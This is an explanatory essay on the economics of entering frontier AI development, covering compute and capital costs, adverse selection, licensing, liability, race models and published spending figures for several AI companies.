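# Entry requirements for frontier AI development and who enters the field

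## What a company needs before it can build a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one at or near the most capable level of its time. Only a few companies build such models, because developing or releasing one requires enormous computing power, a lot of money up front and, increasingly, evidence that the finished model is safe enough to use. These entry requirements change as computing gets cheaper, investors become more or less willing to fund the work, and legislatures pass laws.

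If building a frontier model became ten times cheaper, more companies would presumably try. These entrants could be more or less careful about safety than the incumbents, the companies already building such models. People who left a large laboratory because they thought it reckless might be able to afford to start a rival, but so might people who think safety testing is a waste of time. Incumbents might also do less safety work once they have more competitors, so the field could become less careful even if every entrant were scrupulous.

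### Compute, capital and evidence of safety

Compute means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most compute-intensive stage is pre-training, in which a model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A job that keeps 50,000 chips busy for two months would take 500 chips almost seventeen years, so a small laboratory can't make up for a lack of chips by training for longer.

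The usual measure of the job's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A model trained with 10^26 operations took ten times as much computing as one trained with 10^25.

Capital is the money to pay for all this before there is any revenue. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a start-up without a product has to find investors who will cover the chips and salaries on little more than the founders' reputation. Compute is a separate requirement from capital, even though companies can rent it. A rich company may find that nobody has enough chips to rent out, and a company that already owns large data centres may need far less new money than its rivals.

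Evidence of safety comes in several forms. A licence is permission that a company must get from a public authority before it trains or releases a model. An audit is a formal review of whether a company or its system meets a given standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A company can also set itself a condition. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required that if a model reached the "Critical" risk level, the company would halt further development until its safeguards met a matching standard.

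Compute and capital are natural requirements because they follow from the technology. Evidence of safety is an imposed requirement, since a company can train a model without it and needs it only because a law or the company's own policy demands it. Natural requirements shrink when somebody finds a cheaper method, regardless of what governments want, while a legislature or a board can remove the ones it imposed. The two categories can overlap, since a government can also require companies to hold a minimum amount of capital, as governments do with banks.

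Companies need large amounts of compute to train a frontier model, and AI laws tend to use that compute to decide which companies have legal duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10^26, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives practical reasons for using compute. There are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before development starts, and whoever runs or monitors the data centre may be able to check it.

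In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected rules for frontier models to fall mainly on a few well-resourced companies, because nobody else could afford to build such models. That holds only while computing stays expensive. If computing became ten times cheaper, a fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations would start to cover companies with a tenth of the budget. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore advises against using training compute as the only threshold.

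### Entering at the frontier and entering behind it

Cheaper computing helps a company reach a fixed level of capability, but whether it helps the company reach the frontier depends on how the leaders use the same savings. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold, an entrant can afford to build last year's best model, but the incumbents can spend their old budgets on ten times as much computing and move further ahead.

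Distillation also makes it cheaper to follow the frontier than to lead it. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" model. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. Because the method needs a stronger model to copy from, it can't by itself advance the frontier.

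A company that enters behind the frontier can still matter for safety under the definition that Anderljung and colleagues used. They defined frontier models by what the models might be able to do, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control, rather than by rank. A model with such abilities keeps them after a better model overtakes it. By then the rest of the world has had some time to prepare, which helps, though it's hard to say how much.

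Developing a model and releasing it are separate steps. A company can train a model and use it only in-house, and leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. It can sell access to a model that runs on machines it controls, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters ("weights") anybody can download and run or modify. The company can't withdraw the weights after publishing them, and users can remove the safeguards far more easily than they can with a model offered through an online service.

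A company that kept its model in-house would therefore need a licence only if the rules covered training as well as release. Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility of licences for deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models, but did not commit to either.

Open-weight models also lower the entry requirements for everyone else. A small company that could never pay for pre-training can download a finished model and adapt it. The company then enters behind the frontier, and how far behind depends on how good the open models are. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

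### Different companies, or the same companies behaving differently

The average care taken by frontier AI companies can change because different companies are in the field, which is a selection effect. It can also change because the same companies respond to changes in competition or the rules, which is an incentive effect. Similarly, the used cars on sale in a town might get worse because the owners of good cars have stopped selling (a selection effect), or because the same owners are selling the same cars but have stopped servicing them (an incentive effect).

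Adverse selection occurs when the terms of entry attract or admit mainly the less careful, because outsiders can't tell them apart from the rest. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, using the example of used cars. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon, or bad car, but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them.

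His numerical example shows how this can stop all trade. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so with full information every car could be traded profitably. If buyers can't see the quality and the price is 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, the average quality falls to 0.375, and a buyer values the typical car at about 0.56. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average no more than three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so none are sold.

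This extreme result comes from a deliberately simple model, and trade would survive if buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do. But the mechanism is general. The term comes from insurance, where rising premiums drive away the healthiest customers first.

For AI, the hidden quality is how careful the developer is. Developers know what went wrong during training and how their models did on internal tests, but much of this never becomes public. If customers and investors can't recognise a careful developer, that developer pays for months of testing and earns nothing extra for it. The analogy is imperfect because the buyer of a lemon bears the loss, while much of the harm from an AI model may fall on people who never bought it. Better information alone wouldn't fix this, since a customer who knew exactly how careless a developer was might still prefer the cheaper product.

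Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. Licensing is an entry requirement, and removing such a requirement could plausibly let in low-quality sellers. A rise in accidents after deregulation, the usual evidence for this, is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Take a country that stops licensing coach companies. Before the change the coaches have 2 accidents per million miles. Afterwards new companies run half of all the miles, and the average rises to 3. Here are three ways in which that could happen, with invented numbers:

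| Accidents per million miles | Old companies | New companies | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before deregulation | 2 | none | 2 |
| After: the newcomers are worse | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| After: the old companies slip, and the newcomers match them | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After: the old companies slip badly, and the newcomers are better | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The national average is the same in all three. Where only the newcomers are worse, the rise is entirely a selection effect. Where old and new companies have the same record, it is entirely an incentive effect: the old companies have become less careful, perhaps because lower fares left less money for maintenance. In the last row the newcomers are making the roads safer than they would otherwise be, and anyone who blamed them for the accidents would have it backwards. To tell these apart one needs figures for each company, before and after. (One also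 needs rates. If cheap fares double the traffic, the number of accidents can double with no change in anybody's care.)

Even if newcomers had more accidents, that wouldn't establish adverse selection. Their drivers may be new to the routes, and the difference may fade as they learn. The case for adverse selection would be stronger if the newcomers still had more accidents after gaining experience, and if passengers and insurers couldn't identify them.

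A company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues note. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how one laboratory's weaker standards give the others a market reason to follow. This argument from incentives is plausible, but measuring the effect of competition would require comparing the same company's conduct before and after a rival arrived.

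### Safety commitments as a sign of care

AI developers mostly lack accident records because systematic data on the harms from AI are scarce, so people who want to compare developers tend to compare their safety commitments. A safety commitment is a published promise to test, limit or halt a model under stated conditions. In a typical one, the company promises to tighten security and restrict how people can use a model if tests show that it could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

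Such promises sometimes change what developers do. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold of this kind. But a commitment is a weak sign of safe conduct, and a comparison with Akerlof's guarantees suggests why. A guarantee on a car is informative because the seller pays when the car breaks down, whereas a careless developer can publish a fine-sounding commitment at almost no cost if nobody checks whether the developer keeps it.

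The most prominent early promises from AI companies were eight voluntary commitments, which the White House collected from 2023 without setting up a way to monitor them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft.

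These scores measure what companies disclose, which is only loosely related to how careful they are. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Conversely, several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they didn't make any models that produce either.

The companies' own safety frameworks are more detailed, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* stresses that under them the developer decides what counts as safe, runs the tests and interprets the results. It also reports that several laboratories have delayed or restricted releases after internal tests, so companies don't always judge in their own favour.

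The developer can also rewrite the framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these documents. Of the changes that altered what a commitment required, 64% did not appear clearly in the company's own account of the revision, and on a more lenient reading 30% did not appear at all. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening than a strengthening. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because AI models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. Anyone who judges a developer by its commitments should at least look up the current version and compare it with the old one line by line.

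## How an entry requirement sorts careful developers from careless ones

Suppose 100 companies could try to build a frontier model, and 70 of them are careless about safety and 30 are careful. Each company expects a private gain from entering, and in both groups these gains are spread evenly between $0 and $10bn. Every entrant pays the same entry cost for chips, staff and electricity, and a careful company also spends $2bn on safety. A company enters if its expected gain exceeds its costs. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ratio of careful to careless companies and published safety scores are a rough guide at best.

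If entry costs $7bn, a careless company needs a gain of more than $7bn to enter, and 21 of the 70 careless companies (30%) meet that threshold. A careful company needs a gain of more than $9bn, and only 3 of the 30 careful companies (10%) meet that one, so careful companies make up 12.5% of the field. If entry costs $3bn, 49 careless and 15 careful companies enter, and the careful share rises to 23%.

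Cheaper entry raises the share of careful companies here because the extra $2bn for safety matters most when entry is expensive. At an entry cost of $8bn, no careful companies would enter, but 14 careless ones still would. Cutting the entry cost from $7bn to $3bn brings in 12 careful and 28 careless companies. Of these newcomers, 30% are careful, compared with 12.5% of existing companies, so they raise the overall share. But the number of careless companies also more than doubles.

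Changing the assumptions one at a time gives quite different results:

| Entry cost and other conditions | Careless entrants | Careful entrants | Careful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $7bn | 21 | 3 | 12.5% |
| $3bn | 49 | 15 | 23% |
| $3bn, plus a $2bn compliance cost for everyone | 35 | 9 | 20% |
| $3bn, plus a requirement that costs only the careless $4bn | 21 | 15 | 42% |
| $3bn, but the careless can meet the requirement on paper for $0.5bn | about 45 | 15 | 25% |
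| $7bn, if the careless expect gains of only 0 to $6bn | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| $3bn, if the careless expect gains of only 0 to $6bn | 35 | 15 | 30% |

A flat compliance cost has the same effect as more expensive chips. It drives away 40% of the careful companies, which were already paying for safety, and 29% of the careless ones, so careless companies make up a larger share of those that remain. A requirement that careful companies can meet with the work they already do, but that costs careless ones $4bn, removes 28 careless companies and no careful ones.

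If the $4bn pays for real safety work, the 21 careless companies that spend it are no longer careless, so the requirement has an incentive effect as well as a selection effect. If it pays for a convincing pretence, they remain as careless as before. If a pretence costs only $0.5bn, nearly all the careless companies enter the field, and the share of careful companies is barely higher than with no requirement.

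The last two rows change the gains instead of the costs. In these rows, careless companies expect to earn at most $6bn, perhaps because customers distrust them. A $7bn entry cost then keeps all of them out, and cutting it to $3bn lowers the careful share from 100% to 30%. With the original gains, the same cut raised the careful share. The direction of the effect therefore depends on which companies are at the margin, with expected gains just above or just below their costs. If both groups expect the same gains, a requirement raises the careful share only if it costs careless companies more than careful ones. But a requirement that costs everyone the same can still keep careless companies out if they expect smaller gains.

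### Minimum standards and required investment

Economists worked out much of this for doctors, lawyers and tradesmen. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, Leland (1979) showed that the decline in quality Akerlof described occurs generally in markets where sellers know more than buyers. He then considered a minimum quality standard, such as a licensing requirement, as a remedy.

Akerlof's used-car market, in which nobody trades, can show how such a standard works. Suppose an inspector bans the sale of every car with a quality below two-thirds on a scale from 0 to 2. At a price of 2, all the remaining owners are willing to sell. Their cars have an average quality of 4/3, and buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, so buyers are willing to pay 2 and the sales go ahead. Banning the worst third of the cars lets the other two-thirds be sold, which produces eight-ninths of the gains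 that full information would allow.

If the inspector raises the standard to 1, only half the cars pass. The average car that passes is worth 2.25 to a buyer, so owners of good cars get a better price, but the total gains from trade drop from eight-ninths to three-quarters of the maximum. The owners of good cars would therefore vote for a standard that is too high. Leland reached the same conclusion about professions that set their own standards. Incumbent AI companies that help to write licensing rules have a similar motive, but they may also want to keep their own compliance costs low, so it's less clear whether they would favor stricter or looser rules.

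This depends on an inspector who can see what the buyer can't. If careless sellers can fool the inspector, the example becomes the case in the $0.5bn row of the table.

Even with a good inspector, a minimum standard may do harm. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger confirmed that such standards are not always desirable, and found that some of Leland's results depend on suppliers' opportunity costs, meaning what they give up by entering. In the lemons model, the best suppliers give up the most. If better suppliers instead give up less, Metzger no longer found that licensing always helps or that the market always supplies too much. For AI, the question is whether the most scrupulous researchers give up more than others when they found a company. They may be leaving the best-paid jobs in the industry, or they may already have resigned over safety and have little to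 lose.

Certification is a milder alternative. An authority publishes which sellers meet the standard but lets the others keep selling. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland himself thought that options like this would probably be better than licensing. That seems right for a customer choosing an accountant, but it's less persuasive for a frontier model, because the people in danger may not be its customers.

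Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treated a licence as a required investment in training. A regulator can't watch every operation a surgeon performs, but it can check that the surgeon went to medical school. Training makes good work easier, which reduces moral hazard, here the temptation to do poor work when nobody can tell.

Suppose that entry costs each of the 100 companies $3bn and the law requires every entrant to spend $2bn on safety staff and testing equipment before it trains a model. The careful companies were going to spend that money anyway, so all 15 of them still enter, along with 35 careless ones. The careful share is 30%, compared with 20% under the flat compliance cost. Careless companies pay the same $2bn in both cases, so the share is higher because the regulator counts the work that careful companies already do. The 35 careless entrants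 also now have safety staff and equipment, so an extra test would cost them little, and some might run one.

Shapiro found that licensing benefits customers who value quality highly at the expense of those who don't, since everyone has to pay for the training. It may raise the total benefit if customers can't observe the training. *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021), summarizing his analysis, explains that licensing makes things worse if customers can observe it, because those who want a highly trained professional can already choose one.

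Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated these costs and benefits for occupations that some US states license and others don't. Licensing reduced employment and raised wages. Customers were also willing to pay more, which offset about 80% of the rise in prices, so they seemed to value the change in quality. On average, licensing still reduced the occupation's surplus, the total benefit to workers and customers, by 12%. The results looked better in occupations that more states license. Willingness to pay is a reasonable measure of what a customer gets from a barber, but it leaves out benefits to bystanders, which would be a large part of the case for licensing frontier AI.

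### Developers who could not pay for the harm

In principle, liability could separate careful developers from careless ones without a licence, if developers expected to pay for all the harm they caused. A developer would then enter only if its gain exceeded the expected harm, and it would take every precaution worth its cost. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why liability doesn't have these effects when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause.

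Let *x* be the cost of the care a company takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *h* the harm from an accident. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. But a company with assets *y* can't lose more than *y*. If it must pay for any accident it causes and cares only about its average outcome, it minimises *x + p(x)y* whenever *y* is smaller than *h*, so the fewer assets it has, the less care it takes. It also enters the field too often, because it weighs its gain against only a fraction of the harm.

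Take a start-up that has $1bn in assets and a model with a 1% chance of causing $100bn of harm (the numbers are again invented). The expected harm is $1bn, but the start-up's expected liability is only 1% of its assets, or $10m. A safety programme that costs $100m and halves the risk would prevent $500m of expected harm. It would save the start-up only $5m, so the start-up doesn't buy it. For a company with assets of $20bn, the programme would save $100m and just pay for itself. (This ignores the fact that money spent on safety can't also be lost in a lawsuit, which makes precautions slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt.)

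The start-up's managers may care just as much about safety as the richer company's managers, and would make the same choice if the start-up had more to lose. A developer classed as careless in the model of 100 companies could therefore just have little money.

The liability rule also affects which companies take proper care. Under strict liability, the rule assumed so far, a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell showed that companies take proper care at lower assets under a negligence rule, because doing so frees them from liability. If a court treats the safety programme as proper care, a company that buys it escapes its whole expected liability. The programme then pays for itself at assets of $10bn instead of $20bn, so the start-up with $1bn still doesn't buy it.

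One remedy is to require minimum assets, as regulators have done for American banks and Texas oil producers. Shavell objected that this is a crude test. For example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage even though its expected damage is only $100,000. Requiring its owner to hold $2m would exclude owners with less who would willingly pay the $100,000 and might run the plant fairly safely.

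Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared the people whom an asset requirement rightly excludes with those whom it wrongly excludes. The poorest would take the least care and have the least reason to stay out when the activity does more harm than good, but some of them would gain more than the harm they'd cause. In his model, some minimum is worthwhile exactly when the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm if nobody takes any care. The best minimum is always below the full harm, because people whose assets almost cover the harm already have nearly the right incentives, and excluding them mostly prevents worthwhile activity.

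Compulsory insurance can sort people better than an asset requirement, as an example from Shavell shows. An activity has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does harm of 100, whatever anybody does, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and one-third would gain 15, so ideally only those who would gain 15 would take part. Without any requirement, someone with assets of 40 expects to lose only 4, so they take part even for a gain of 5. An asset requirement of 50 prevents this, but it also excludes poorer people who would gain 15. If the state instead requires everyone who takes part to have cover for the full 100, taking part costs each of them 10 on average. Anybody with assets of 10 can afford that, and people who would gain only 5 choose to stay out.

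Care makes no difference in that example. When it does, whether an insurance requirement works better than an asset requirement depends on whether insurers can observe how careful people are. If they can, they charge careful people less, and Shavell proved that the best insurance requirement then beats the best asset requirement. If they can't, insurance makes people less careful because somebody else pays for the accident. Even a person whom an accident would bankrupt anyway has less to lose after buying a policy, since someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left. Insurers of frontier AI companies would have few accident records from which to judge a developer's care, so at present they may well be closer to the second case.

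Shavell also pointed out that such requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm harms only its own customers, because customers take the danger into account when they decide what to buy. The case for them is much stronger when the harm falls on others.

### More developers, whoever they are

For some dangers, the number of developers matters more than the mix of careful and careless ones. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member acting alone can do something that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research. All the members mean well, and each acts only if they judge that the benefits exceed the harm. But a single member who badly overestimates the benefits can still cause harm, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

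If each of *n* actors has an independent probability *p* of going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10%, this probability is 65% for 10 actors and 96% for 30. To keep it at 65% with 30 actors, each would have to be cautious enough to lower *p* to about 3.5%. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is probably the clearest example of this in AI.

The formula exaggerates the effect of adding more actors if they make the same mistakes. Thirty companies that all relied on one flawed safety test would tend to all go ahead or all hold back, and if they always made the same decision, the probability would stay at 10%. Bostrom and colleagues proposed that each actor be less ready to act on its own judgment than if it were alone. A licensing authority can have a similar effect by replacing many separate decisions with one, although everyone then depends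 on that authority's judgment.

The share of entrants that are careful can be a poor guide to the total danger. Suppose that each careless entrant has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and each careful one 0.2%. Applying the same formula to the 100 companies gives a 35% chance of at least one disaster at an entry cost of $7bn. At $3bn the chance is 64%, even though the careful share is nearly twice as high. Adding the flat $2bn compliance cost reduces the careful share again, but it lowers the chance of disaster to 52% because fewer companies enter. The requirement that adds $4bn only to careless companies' costs lowers it to 37% and keeps all 15 careful companies.

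These figures assume that each company's risk stays the same regardless of who else is in the field. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how teams might change their behaviour in response to one another. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

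A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. All the teams have the same preferences, so none is careless by nature. Any danger that an extra team adds by making the others cut corners is therefore an incentive effect.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If they all know each other's capabilities, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* in capability and chooses a safety of *s*. The runner-up can win with a safety of just under *s − d*, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. Undercutting the leader is therefore worthwhile if *s* is greater than *d/e*, so the leader chooses a safety of *d/e*, up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, the gap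 between the top two tends to be smaller, so the leader tends to choose less safety.

If a team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), again up to 1, where *n* is the number of teams. If it doesn't know even that, it chooses μ/(*ne*), with the same maximum. The chances of disaster when μ is 1 are as follows:

| What each team knows | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
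| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only its own capability | 0.05 | 37% | 31% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but there are exceptions. In the last row, the teams hardly mind who wins, so an extra rival makes them cut safety only a little. The best of five teams is also likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions and still stay ahead. Extra teams also add no danger, up to a point, if capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With a μ of 5 and an enmity of 1, five teams that don't know their own capabilities all choose complete safety, but a sixth team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 17%.

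The assumptions that only one team can win and that safety only slows a team down may fit a race to a decisive breakthrough, but they poorly describe an ordinary market, where several companies can make money and customers pay more for a product that doesn't embarrass them.

### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety training and then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. The provider pays nothing for accidents, but it has a reason to prevent them because it can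 charge more for a safer model.

In this model, the threat that another provider will enter lowers fees but doesn't change investment in safety. As a simplified example, suppose that an agency is better off by 100 with the AI model than without it, and that the two sides split this equally, so the fee is 50 above the provider's running costs. Extra safety training would make the model worth 30 more to the agency, so the fee would rise by 15. If a potential entrant offers the agency an alternative worth 40, only 60 is left to split, and the fee falls to 30 above running costs. But the extra training still adds 30 to what they split, so it still earns the provider 15, and the provider has as much reason to pay for it as before.

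The result depends on the entrant improving the agency's alternative and changing nothing else. If the entrant also weakened the provider's bargaining position, so that the provider got a quarter of the gains instead of half, the extra training would earn the provider only 7.5. In Tsoy's formulas, investment rises with the provider's bargaining power until other limits bind. If the entrant could copy the safety training, its offer would also improve by 30, and the provider would earn nothing from the investment.

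The provider also has to stay in business. Tsoy found that if an entrant would match the provider's investment in safety, the provider makes a profit only with enough customers. It pays for the training once and collects a fee from every agency, so with few agencies it can't recover the cost. If agencies use open-weight models only as an alternative to mention while bargaining, the models just lower the fee. When agencies build on them, total investment in safety is generally lower, because no provider is paying for training that benefits every agency.

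Entry among the agencies has a different effect. Another competitor reduces each agency's profits and therefore its spending on safety, but it also gives the provider one more customer for the same training. An extra agency can lower total investment in safety when there are few agencies and raise it when there are many.

The assumption that matters most for frontier AI is that customers bear the harm from accidents. If two-thirds of the harm in the simplified example fell on outsiders, the extra training would be worth only 10 to the agency and would earn the provider 5, with or without an entrant. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Testing whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon mostly protects people who aren't customers, so the finding that entry has no effect on safety investment doesn't apply to such tests.

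## Compute, capital and the companies that have entered since 2023

The $3bn and $7bn entry costs in the example of the 100 companies were made up. Published figures for the cost of a frontier model vary from a few hundred million dollars to more than $40bn, mostly because people count different things. The lowest figures cover only the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. Higher ones cover the whole research budget, including experiments and unreleased models, and the highest are the price of a data centre.

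### The training run, the research budget and the data centre

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5bn on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500m went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and other research. A newcomer that had to repeat all of this work would spend about ten times the cost of the final runs.

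Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took a minority of the money there too. Multiplying the first two columns gives the third:

| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | about $480m |
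| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | about $32m |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | about $27m |

The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate how much compute went into some of the models and what the Chinese companies paid per hour for chips.

The final training run can get cheaper while the research budget grows. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Denain and Wu's work, cites a projection that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise to about $9bn in 2025.

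Budgets have grown a lot since then. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50bn on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total covers both research and serving customers, which Epoch AI estimates took roughly equal shares of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If the split were the same in 2026, research would take about $25bn, five times the 2024 figure. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433m in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

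The size of a data centre is usually given as its electrical power. OpenAI rented 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 GW two years earlier. In a cost model from May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt American facility costs $38bn up front and $0.9bn a year to operate. Its earlier estimate was $44bn, including $30bn for computing hardware. The research firm Bernstein estimated $35bn, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia, which sells the chips, estimated $50bn to $60bn. Bernstein thought Nvidia was basing its figure on later generations of chips.

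The owner also has to keep replacing the chips. In Epoch AI's model, the one-gigawatt facility costs about $8.5bn a year when the up-front price is spread over the life of the buildings and equipment. The annual cost rises to about $13bn if the computing equipment lasts only three years and drops to $7bn if it lasts seven.

### Renting and borrowing

A company can avoid the up-front price of chips by renting them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the owner still has to pay for the chips, and will want some assurance that the customer can keep paying rent for years.

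In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9bn a year, it announced plans to invest $50bn in American computing infrastructure. Lenders have since committed nearly that much, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). For the chips, a separate company borrows up to $34.5bn, buys Google's specialised chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loans, and if it stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the chips. Broadcom, which profits when companies install more of these chips, has promised to cover losses on $30bn of the debt, up to a limit. The lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30bn but wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5bn, which has no such guarantee and is repaid last.

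Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, but this probably doesn't help start-ups much. A company with no revenue can't promise lenders five years of payments, and its suppliers have less reason to guarantee its debts, so it mostly has to raise money by selling shares.

The leaders' demand also raises the price for everyone else. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting GPUs, the chips that most developers use, had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. There are still plenty of chips that the leaders don't use. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

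### Leading gets dearer while copying gets cheaper

Suppose the leaders spend $1bn on a model in year 0 and triple their spending every year. Better methods and cheaper chips meanwhile cut the cost of reaching any given level of capability to a third each year. (The tripling is realistic, since OpenAI's compute spending has grown about that fast and Anthropic's faster. The falling costs are only for illustration.)

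| Year | Reaching the frontier | Matching last year's frontier | Matching the year-0 frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1bn | not applicable | $1bn |
| 1 | $3bn | $330m | $330m |
| 2 | $9bn | $1bn | $110m |
| 3 | $27bn | $3bn | $37m |
| 4 | $81bn | $9bn | $12m |

By year 4, anyone with $12m can build a model that cost $1bn at the start. If that model was capable enough to be dangerous, far more developers could now build it, even though very few can afford to build a frontier model.

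Staying one year behind costs only a ninth as much as leading, but this cost also triples every year. In year 2, a company that spends $1bn on each model can match the frontier of year 1. In year 4, $1bn only matches the frontier of year 2, so the company is two years behind even though its models have kept improving.

Part of the real saving comes from chips, which have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, cutting the cost of a fixed job by about 23%. Better algorithms produce the same result with fewer operations, and they spread quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model in January 2025. Sometimes followers only need to know that something is possible. Denain and Wu point out that they can also learn from publications and rumours,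 or study a finished model to work out how it was built.

Followers can also train on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude to do this. If the leaders got better at detecting and blocking such extraction, following them would become more expensive again, though it's unclear by how much.

A follower that can skip the failed experiments should be able to spend more of its research budget on final runs, and Denain and Wu looked for this in their figures. MiniMax fits the prediction, spending 22.6% on final runs compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai doesn't really. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, one of which could have cost anywhere from $5m to $51m to train. The figures cover only three companies and are too uncertain to show how much followers save.

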